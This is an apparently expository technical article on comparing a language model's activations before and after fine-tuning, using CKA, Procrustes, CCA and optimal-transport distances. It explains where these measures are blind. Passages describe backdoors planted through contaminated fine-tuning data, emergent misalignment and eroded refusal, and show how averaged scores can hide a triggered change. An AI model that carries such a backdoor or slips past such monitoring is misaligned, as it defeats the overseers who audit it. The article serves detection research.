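# Measuring What Fine-Tuning Changed Inside a Model with Distributional Distances

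## What is being compared when a model is compared before and after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A developer trains a base model, which may be a raw text predictor or a finished chat model, on a smaller collection of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. The resulting fine-tuned model has somewhat different weights, the numbers that determine its output. The obvious way to check the result is to test what the fine-tuned model writes. Another is to run the same text through both models, record the numbers each computes on the way to an answer, and measure how far apart the two records are. The usual measure is a similarity index such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which reduces a whole layer to one score between 0 and 1. Other measures include maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), from statistics, and the Wasserstein distance,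 from optimal transport.

Researchers call the wider field model diffing. Much of it tries to identify what changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes methods that learn a dictionary of features from the differences between two models. A distance is easier to compute but less detailed, because it measures only how much changed. What that amount means depends on choices made before the calculation.

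### Layers, activations and adapters

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In most of the studies below, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer.

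Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside them. A layer of the base model computes Wx from an input x, and the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. Matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B maps those back to full width. With a width of 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model, and afterwards the developer can add BA to W. The term BAx stays within r directions at the layer where it is added, but the later layers are nonlinear and spread the change in activations across more directions.

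A researcher runs the same probe set of N inputs through both models. At a given layer, this yields a matrix X from the base model and a matrix Y from the fine-tuned one, each with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the general problem in these terms. Each row of X comes from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. A paired comparison uses this correspondence, while an unpaired comparison ignores it and treats the rows as two collections of points.

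### Choices before any distance

A prompt of fifty tokens produces fifty activations at each layer, but a row holds only one. In chat models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole request. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) both use the last token. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens (mean pooling). This steadies the measurement, but it also divides a change at a single token by the number of tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the first five tokens of unrelated texts. There is little content to respond to that early in a text, so a consistent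 difference there is probably a standing bias.

The choice of layer varies as much. Billa samples seven depths, from a tenth of the way up the model to the top, to draw a profile. Nghiem and colleagues use one layer per model, which they pick by testing where artificially pushing the activations changes the output most while the text stays coherent.

Normalisation can matter more than either. Billa subtracts the average row from each matrix (centring) and scales both matrices to the same overall size. If fine-tuning had added the same vector to every activation, centring would make X and Y identical, and any distance between them would be zero. Nghiem and colleagues keep that average shift because they want to measure it. They divide it by the length of the base model's mean activation, because typical lengths differ about 80-fold between the models they study.

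The studies also use different prompts. Nghiem and colleagues use 115 neutral ones. Hossain and colleagues use 40 harmful and 40 harmless ones, but only 38 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless prompts are distinct, and the repeats add rows to the matrices without adding information. Billa replaced a probe set of 290 inputs with random Wikipedia sentences and found the same ranking of training objectives by how steeply change rises with depth. This suggests that measurements of broad changes across a whole model don't depend much on the choice of prompts, but it doesn't show that random sentences would reveal a change that appears only when the model is asked for bomb-making instructions.

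### Geometry, cloud and displacement

Once X and Y exist, there are three different things to compare.

One thing to compare is the geometry among the inputs, meaning which prompts lie close together and which lie far apart within each model. A researcher computes the N × N table of similarities or distances between the rows of X, does the same for Y, and compares the tables. CKA is a method of this kind. Another is the cloud, which is the rows treated as a sample from a distribution, without tracking which prompt produced which point. Wasserstein distances and MMD usually compare clouds. The last is the displacement, which is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation for the same input. The mean shift is the average displacement over the probe set.

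A toy example with four prompts and a one-dimensional layer shows the difference between them. The base model gives the values 0, 1, 5 and 6 at that layer.

| What fine-tuning does | New values | Distances among prompts | Cloud | Displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every value | 10, 11, 15, 16 | unchanged | moved | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Swaps the second and third prompts | 0, 5, 1, 6 | changed | unchanged | 0, 4, −4, 0 |
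| Reverses every sign | 0, −1, −5, −6 | unchanged | changed | 0, −2, −10, −12 |

The swap also leaves the mean unchanged, so neither an unpaired comparison nor the average displacement detects it. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues explain that each measure is invariant to certain transformations, such as rotation, rescaling or adding a constant, so it cannot distinguish two sets of activations that differ only by one of these. This invariance is useful only when the transformation is a meaningless relabelling rather than a real change in the model.

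The displacement is the most complete of the three, because if every displacement is zero, nothing else can differ. But subtracting one model's activation from the other's makes sense only if each dimension means the same thing in both models.

### Why the two models share their axes

A given coordinate does not mean the same thing in two models that were trained separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the architecture does not fix the axes and each training run settles on its own. In practice the axes are not completely arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that individual coordinates do carry special significance, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps dimension by dimension.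 McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds and found that their activations differ by what looks like a random rotation. McCann studied only one toy model and one very small language model, so the exact form of the result may not carry over to large ones. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found a looser version that holds more widely. Models from different families agree approximately up to a rotation, though the study compared vectors for how activations influence the output, not the activations themselves. When two models differ in width, one model's activations cannot be subtracted from the other's, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) first fits a map between the two spaces.

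A fine-tuned model inherits its axes from the base model. Training starts from the base model's weights, and gradient descent does not push toward rotating the whole stream, because a rotation would leave the loss unchanged. The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on a model from one seed to the activations of a model from another, it reconstructed them worse than a constant guess would have. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on earlier work reporting that such dictionaries transfer well between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took fine-tuned versions of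 BERT, a small language model, and fed the output of one version's early layers into the later layers of another, with no adjustment in between. This barely reduced accuracy when the models were joined at an early layer. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) found that medical fine-tunes in three model families keep most of the base model's pattern of active and inactive neurons.

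The inheritance is approximate. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction linked to backtracking (stopping to reconsider) from a base model and from its reasoning-trained descendant. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would score near 0. McCann also reports that the rotation account holds between checkpoints of a single training run, which suggests that long enough training can rotate the axes even without restarting from scratch. For the short fine-tuning runs common in safety research, direct subtraction seems a reasonable default.

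### Detecting, localising, judging

Detecting a change means establishing that the two models differ at all. This is nearly trivial with paired activations, because any change to the weights will move some activation a little. Comparing clouds requires a statistical test, because clouds from two different samples of prompts would differ somewhat even if the same model had produced both.

Localising a change means finding the layers, inputs or directions where it occurs. The BERT models of Brown and colleagues all did about equally well on their training task, but some had learned grammar, while others had learned a shortcut, based on overlapping words, that failed on harder tests. Splicing and CKA both located the difference in the later layers using only data from the training task.

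Judging whether a change matters is harder, because harmless fine-tuning also moves activations substantially, as Nghiem and colleagues found. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar activations can yield different outputs, and that different activations can yield similar ones. Linking a measured change to a harm therefore requires separate evidence about the model's behaviour.

The first of three harms that recur in this literature is loss of refusal. Chat models are trained to decline requests for help with things like violence and fraud, and fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian, an IBM model that screens requests for other systems, on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero, though its answers became incoherent rather than helpful. *RefusalGuard* (2026)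 describes the internal structure behind refusal as weakening gradually during fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Nghiem and colleagues credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model a standard set of questions and calculating the share of its answers that another model grades as misaligned.

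A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by adding contaminated examples to the fine-tuning data. Without the trigger, the model may behave just as it did before.

### What an average can hide

Backdoors are the clearest example of how a single score can mislead. If one prompt in a probe set of 1,000 contains the trigger, and that prompt's activation moves by 10 units while the others don't change, the mean shift is 0.01 units. If no prompt contains the trigger, there may be no shift to measure.

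A change in few directions can go unnoticed in much the same way. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on a logical-inference task and compared its activations with the base model's on 100 held-out examples. At a late layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.960. When a sparse autoencoder converted the same activations into features, the similarity was 0.557. Part of the gap may come from the autoencoder, which was fitted to the base model and whose features switch on at sharp thresholds. But 0.960 is also further from "unchanged" than it sounds, because it allows a perpendicular displacement more than a quarter as long as the activation itself. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that even crosscoders, a finer tool that learns one dictionary for both models, struggle when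 narrow fine-tuning makes small, localised changes. They had to add a training term that favours directions in which the models differ.

Averaging helps when every input shares the change, because unrelated variation cancels and the shared part remains. *Narrow Finetuning* relies on this when it averages displacements over 10,000 texts. When a change affects only some inputs, the natural remedy is a conditional comparison, which measures those inputs, such as harmful requests, separately from the rest. This works only if the researcher knows which inputs to separate, and with a backdoor, only the attacker may know that.

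## What does CKA measure, and which changes does it leave out?

CKA measures how similarly two models' representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from earlier work on kernels to compare neural networks. Most researchers use the linear version, which is described here.

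### Building the score

CKA first centres X and Y, the matrices of base and fine-tuned activations for the N prompts. Centring multiplies each matrix by H = I − 11ᵀ/N, where 1 is a column of ones. From here on, X and Y are the centred matrices unless stated otherwise.

The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for prompts i and j. This entry is large and positive when both activations differ from the average in the same direction. The fine-tuned model gives a second table, L = YYᵀ.

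The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far the two tables agree. It multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adds up the products:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KL) / (N − 1)²

The same number is the sum of the squared covariances between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other. It is therefore zero only when no dimension of the base model has any linear correlation with any dimension of the fine-tuned one. HSIC also grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides that out:

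CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector.

In a one-dimensional layer, CKA reduces to the squared correlation. The four prompts of the earlier toy example had base values 0, 1, 5 and 6. Adding 10 to each value gives a CKA of 1, and so does reversing every sign. Swapping the values of the second and third prompts gives (10/26)², or about 0.15.

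### Why the widest directions dominate

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis ranks those directions by variance. In terms of the Gram matrix, K = Σ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. The eigenvalue λᵢ is proportional to the variance along the i-th component, and the unit vector uᵢ lists where the N prompts fall along it. Similarly, L = Σ μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. Substituting both sums into the trace gives

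tr(KL) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

The eigenvectors of K are orthonormal, so tr(KK) = Σ λᵢ² = ‖λ‖², and likewise tr(LL) = ‖μ‖². Therefore

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (‖λ‖ ‖μ‖)

Each ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between the prompts' scores on one base component and their scores on one fine-tuned component. CKA weights it by the product of the two components' variances. A component with ten times the standard deviation of another has 100 times the variance, so it gets 10,000 times the weight when both models share these components.

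Suppose a base model has one component with variance 100 and ten with variance 1. Fine-tuning leaves the large component unchanged and replaces the other ten with patterns unrelated to anything in the base model. CKA is then 10,000/10,010, or 0.999, although ten of the eleven components and 9% of the variance are new. If refusal depended on one of the replaced components, it could disappear while CKA stayed near 1.

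### Three changes that leave CKA at 1

The first step of the calculation cancels a constant shift. If the same vector c is added to every row of the raw activations, so that Y = X + 1cᵀ, then HY = HX because H1 = 0.

Rotating the activations X doesn't change their Gram matrix XXᵀ. If Y = XQ with QQᵀ = I, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The same holds for reflections and for reordering the neurons.

Uniform rescaling does not change CKA, because the normalisation cancels it. If Y = aX, then L = a²K, which multiplies the numerator of CKA by a² and the denominator by √(a⁴) = a².

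These properties suited Kornblith and colleagues' aim of comparing networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Such networks have no common axes, so a measure that changed under rotation would make them all look different. But they argued against making the measure invariant to every invertible linear transformation, since these can stretch some directions more than others. The directions with the most variance tend to correspond across networks trained from different starts, and they thought a similarity index should use that information.

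As a check, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network and looked for each layer's closest match in every other copy. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for HSIC without the normalisation and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis. On transformers the differences were much smaller, and all the indices they tried identified corresponding layers well above chance. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives the same reason for using CKA on separately trained language models, and adds that a high score does not identify which features the models share.

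Most of this justification doesn't apply when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The two models share their axes, at least approximately, so adding a vector to every activation is a real change to the model. If fine-tuning only added the same "comply with the request" vector at some layer for every prompt, CKA at that layer would be exactly 1. CKA might drop at later layers because they are nonlinear, but it isn't guaranteed to.

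### Procrustes distance, CCA and a Gaussian kernel

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures what is left over:

d² = min over rotations Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of singular values. Researchers usually centre both matrices and scale them to unit length first, so d² ranges from 0 to 2 and has the same invariances as CKA. Without these optional steps, a shift or a rescaling generally increases the distance.

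Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in each model along which the prompts' positions correlate best, then the next-best pair, and so on. One summary is the mean squared correlation, R² = Σ ρᵢ²/p, where p is the number of dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals Σᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²/p, which is the numerator of CKA with the variances removed. A direction that contains only faint noise therefore counts as much as the largest component. CCA is also invariant to every invertible linear transformation. They proved that any index with this property gives the same result for every full-rank set of activations once the dimensions equal or outnumber the inputs, so using CCA on a model 4,096 dimensions wide requires more than 4,096 prompts. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations.

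CKA with a Gaussian kernel follows the same steps as linear CKA but fills the tables with exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) instead of dot products, so an entry is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant prompts. The bandwidth σ is usually a fixed fraction of the median distance between prompts. A small fraction limits the comparison to near neighbours. In the layer-matching test, accuracy was 80.6% with σ at 0.2 times the median and 99.3% at 0.8 times, no better than with linear CKA.

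| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Weight on a direction | Result in the eleven-component example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | variance squared | 0.999 (1 = identical) |
| Procrustes distance, squared | rotation; shift and rescaling if the data are centred and scaled | variance | 0.18 (0 = identical, maximum 2) |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | any invertible linear map, and a shift | equal | 0.09 (1 = identical) |
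| Gaussian-kernel CKA | shift, rotation; rescaling if σ follows the median distance | depends on σ | depends on σ |

The Procrustes result is 9% of its maximum, which is exactly the share of the variance that fine-tuning replaced. CKA measures the same change as 0.1%.

### Tests against what a model can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked whether the measures respond to damage. They took activations from BERT base, which has 768 dimensions, and deleted principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they tested how well a linear classifier could tell positive from negative sentences using what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

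In the last layer, CKA crossed that threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85% (70% accuracy) and PWCCA at about 55% (75% accuracy). Ding and colleagues summarize this as CKA failing to detect changes outside the top ten principal components, though the remaining 3% of 768 components is closer to 23. The threshold is high for fine-tuning research because two separately trained models probably differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version. A lower threshold would make all three measures look more sensitive, but it wouldn't change the weighting that makes CKA the least sensitive of the three.

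Ding and colleagues also tested 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on one inference task with different random seeds. All did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch a word-overlap shortcut. Using only ordinary data, Ding and colleagues measured each model's distance from the best one. The rank correlation between these distances and the accuracy gaps, averaged over layers, was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. So all three gave some information about a failure that didn't show up on the ordinary data. In tests of antonyms and numerical reasoning, where the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

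CKA can also fail in the other direction and collapse when nothing of consequence has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some rows of X move a distance c in one direction and the rest stay put. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D

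In this formula, ρ is the share of rows that stayed (at most half), m is their mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of a row, and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions share the variance. The limit exists because the shift eventually becomes the largest component of the altered copy. The result then depends only on how strongly the original already separated the rows that moved from the rows that didn't. In the four-prompt example, the limit is 0.96 if the last two prompts move, since they were already far from the first two, but 0.04 if the first and third move. The limit is close to zero when a single point out of tens of thousands moves.

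This matters for refusal because CKA can detect a shift that affects only harmful requests, but not one that every prompt shares. However, if the base model already keeps harmful and harmless requests far apart, and fine-tuning pushes them further apart along the same line, the score may hardly drop.

Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved the representations of a group of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move, but CKA fell to nearly zero. They also retrained a network so that its layer-by-layer CKA scores, when plotted, formed pictures such as a Christmas tree and a sword, while accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original 85.9%. They noted that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications,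 and they did not want to discredit CKA. Their warning was mainly about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as open models downloaded from the internet, which a safety auditor may have to examine.

Later work has also found changes that CKA misses. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to read handwritten digits and added a penalty that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Over 20 random seeds, CKA averaged 0.976 both with and without the penalty, and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. Yet the specialised networks relied on different internal pathways and did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits (28% correct against 32%). The networks were tiny and the loss of robustness was small, so the result mostly illustrates that neurons can produce the same relations among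 inputs in different ways.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, list several earlier criticisms that similarity indices ignore function. They favour stitching, the layer-splicing method that Brown and colleagues tried on BERT. But ordinary stitching can miss differences between networks, because networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still work when joined. Their version also checks which inputs each network treats as the same.

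### Fewer prompts than dimensions

Raw CKA is biased upward, and the bias is large when the probe set has fewer prompts than the model has dimensions. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared matrices of independent random numbers and found that the score rose as one matrix grew wider. They quote an approximation that, for two unrelated random matrices of width p, reduces to p/(p + N + 1), where N is the number of prompts. At a width of 4,096, this gives a score of 0.98 for 100 prompts and 0.80 for 1,000.

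Real activations have a lower chance-level score because a few directions hold most of their variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the exact average score after randomly re-pairing the prompts as √(D₁D₂)/(N − 1), where N is the number of prompts and D₁ and D₂ are the two models' participation ratios. With 100 prompts and a participation ratio of 20 in each model, that score is about 0.20. Many safety studies use around a hundred prompts, so this bias can make a model look less changed than it is.

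The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables. A diagonal entry is the dot product of a prompt's activation with itself, which is large in both models whether or not they have anything in common. The debiased estimator therefore starts from uncentred Gram matrices, sets their diagonals to zero to give K̃ and L̃, and corrects the centring to match:

HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1/(N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

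Putting HSICᵤ into the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can be slightly negative. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that it averages zero under random re-pairing, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports shuffled-pair scores of at most 0.0005 with 25,000 samples. Some bias remains when the models are related, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. Their alternative drops the normalisation and uses HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L), which has an unbiased estimator but depends on the scale of the activations. This quantity is also a special case of MMD, applied to the geometry among inputs rather than to the activation clouds themselves.

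A more general remedy is to shuffle the prompts of one model a few hundred times and use the resulting scores to set the zero point. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Earlier work had found that more capable language models resemble vision models more closely. After the correction, the correlation between capability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For CKA, shuffling gives nearly the same correction as the debiased formula.

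Shuffling only tests whether two models are more similar than unrelated models would be. Almost any fine-tuned model will score far above chance against its own base, so this test can't show whether fine-tuning changed the model. To determine that, we have to compare its score with what an unchanged or harmlessly changed model would score.

### A few enormous activations

In many language models, a handful of coordinates take values far larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition that counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers where the values are very large, one or two principal components can account for 50–90% of the variance.

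Centring removes a huge coordinate value if every row shares it, but not if only some rows do. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found such outliers on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, always in the same few dimensions. A probe set that pools tokens from all positions will therefore mix rows with and without them. Suppose 999 rows each lie about 50 units from the average, and one more row has a coordinate of 8,000. That row accounts for 96% of the variance and, because CKA squares variances, more than 99% of the weight. If fine-tuning leaves the outlier in place, CKA will be close to 1 whatever happens to the other 999 rows. Studies that take only the last token of a chat prompt are less affected, since that token is usually the same piece of formatting.

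The usual fix is to delete the coordinates that cause the problem. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. *LastOPD* (2026) found that the largest channel in each of five models was 32 to 83 times the median one, and it computes its scores both with and without the top 1% of channels. Deleting coordinates makes the score no longer invariant to rotation, but that matters little when the two models share their axes. Reporting both scores seems safer, because fine-tuning may have changed the deleted channels too.

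### The case for CKA

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA's invariances deliberately. A measure without them, such as how far activations move, can suggest a large change in a network that still performs its original task well. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image network on a sequence of tasks while mixing in stored examples from earlier ones. Accuracy on the first task stayed high throughout, even though the network's activations for a fixed set of first-task images drifted further from their original values with each new task. The geometry among those images, which they measured with CKA, was much more stable.

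CKA has also predicted performance well in some comparisons. In a test by Ding and colleagues that varied the layer and random seed of BERT models, its rank correlation with differences in classifier accuracy was 0.88 on one task and 0.91 on another, slightly higher than that of Procrustes distance. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. CKA tracked differences in task performance closely when the images all came from one domain, but only weakly on specialised collections such as medical images. They saw similar trends with linear and Gaussian kernels, so the probe set seems to matter more than the kernel.

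None of these studies tests whether CKA predicts harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned language model better than displacement does. Si and Qin's result is also less reassuring for short fine-tuning runs, because all the layers of their network kept training through many tasks, so the later layers could adjust as the earlier ones drifted. After a brief fine-tune, the later layers are still close to those of the base model, so a shift in their input is more likely to change what the model does.

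## What do optimal transport distances add?

CKA stays at 1 when fine-tuning adds the same vector, of any length, to every activation. Optimal transport distances register this shift. They treat each model's activations as a cloud of equally weighted points and measure how far the weight must move to turn the base model's cloud into the fine-tuned model's. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, trace this transport problem to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move earth with the least effort.

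### Couplings and the cheapest pairing

A coupling is a plan for the move. For N base activations xᵢ and N fine-tuned activations yⱼ, it is an N × N table π whose entry πᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry is negative, and every row and column sums to 1/N, so all the weight leaves the base cloud and each fine-tuned point receives its share. If the cost of carrying a weight is the squared distance, the cheapest plan defines the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂:

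W₂² = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

A plan may split the weight at one point among several destinations. When both clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, allowing splits never lowers the minimum cost, so searching the one-to-one pairings is enough.

Suppose a one-dimensional layer gives prompts A, B and C the values 0, 3 and 9 in the base model, and 4, 1 and 13 after fine-tuning. There are six possible pairings:

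| Destinations of A, B and C | Squared distances | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 13 | 1, 1, 16 | 6 |
| 4, 1, 13 (the actual moves) | 16, 4, 16 | 12 |
| 1, 13, 4 | 1, 100, 25 | 42 |
| 4, 13, 1 | 16, 100, 64 | 60 |
| 13, 1, 4 | 169, 4, 25 | 66 |
| 13, 4, 1 | 169, 1, 64 | 78 |

The best pairing has a mean squared distance of 6, so W₂ = √6, or about 2.45. In one dimension, matching the points in order of size always gives the minimum, so we don't need to list the pairings.

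### The mean term and the covariance term

With squared distances, the transport cost splits exactly into two parts, one from the shift in the average and one from everything else. In the example, the average rises from 4 to 6, which accounts for 2² = 4 of the 6 units. The other 2 come from the cloud spreading out.

When both clouds are Gaussian, W₂ has a closed form. Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures*, give it in terms of the means m and covariance matrices Σ:

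W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The trace is the covariance term. If the two clouds vary along the same directions, it is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those directions. For clouds that aren't Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on W₂². For the three prompts, the bound is 5.84 and the true value is 6. The bound can be much looser if a cloud changes shape but keeps its mean and covariance, as when one cluster splits into two with the same overall spread.

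Large coordinates are a problem for W₂², but less so than for CKA, because W₂² weights each direction by its variance rather than its variance squared. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) finds that large-magnitude features dominate the Gaussian formula when it is applied across a network's layers, so it rescales the statistics by those of the original data.

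### Displacement as an upper bound

The prompts define a coupling of their own, which sends each base activation to the fine-tuned activation for the same prompt. Its cost is the mean squared displacement. W₂² is the minimum over all couplings, so it can't exceed this:

W₂ ≤ √(Σᵢ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² / N)

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square displacement. In the example it is √12, or 3.46, while W₂ is 2.45. Of the 12 units of mean squared displacement, 4 come from the common shift, 2 from the spreading and 6 from A and B changing places. W₂² leaves out those last 6 because the swap rearranges the prompts within the cloud without changing the cloud itself. If harmful and harmless requests changed places, W₂ could be close to zero while the displacement was large, which would be a serious omission in a study of refusal.

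Often there is no gap at all. Suppose someone matches each yᵢ to another base point x_σ(i) instead of to xᵢ. Writing dᵢ for the displacement and Δᵢ for xᵢ − x_σ(i), the total cost changes by

Σᵢ (‖Δᵢ‖² + 2⟨dᵢ, Δᵢ⟩)

If fine-tuning moves each prompt's representation by no more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the base cloud, pairing each prompt with itself minimises the total squared distance, and W₂ equals the root-mean-square displacement exactly. The condition only needs to hold after subtracting the mean shift from every displacement. A short fine-tune measured on varied prompts may well satisfy it, in which case an optimal transport solver gives the same number as averaging the squared displacements and taking the square root.

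### What the plan shows

A transport plan also contains more detail than the distance. For example, a probe set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests might form two clusters in the base model. If 90 of the 100 activations lie where the harmless cluster was after fine-tuning, any plan must move 40% of the weight from the harmful cluster to the harmless one, and the entries of π give the starting points and destinations. This works even if the two models received different prompts.

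But the plan shows only the smallest total movement that could produce the change. In the three-prompt example, it sends A to 1, when A actually went to 4. With a shared probe set, the real destinations are already known, so the plan is mainly useful for comparison with them. Researchers have also used transport maps to change a model's behaviour. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) fits a map from a model's activations on toxic sentences to its activations on non-toxic ones.

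The points can be neurons instead of prompts. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) computes a transport plan between the neurons of an image network before and after fine-tuning. The plan's trace is 1 if every neuron's activity still resembles its own earlier activity more than any other neuron's. The traces were often lower, which suggests that neurons can exchange roles during fine-tuning, possibly in large numbers. If this also happens in language models, it would weaken the assumption that base and fine-tuned models share the same axes.

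### Sinkhorn and sliced approximations

The number of steps needed to solve the transport problem exactly grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of samples. This is manageable for a probe set of 1,000 prompts, but approximations become necessary when a study pools many thousands of tokens or recomputes the distance at every training step.

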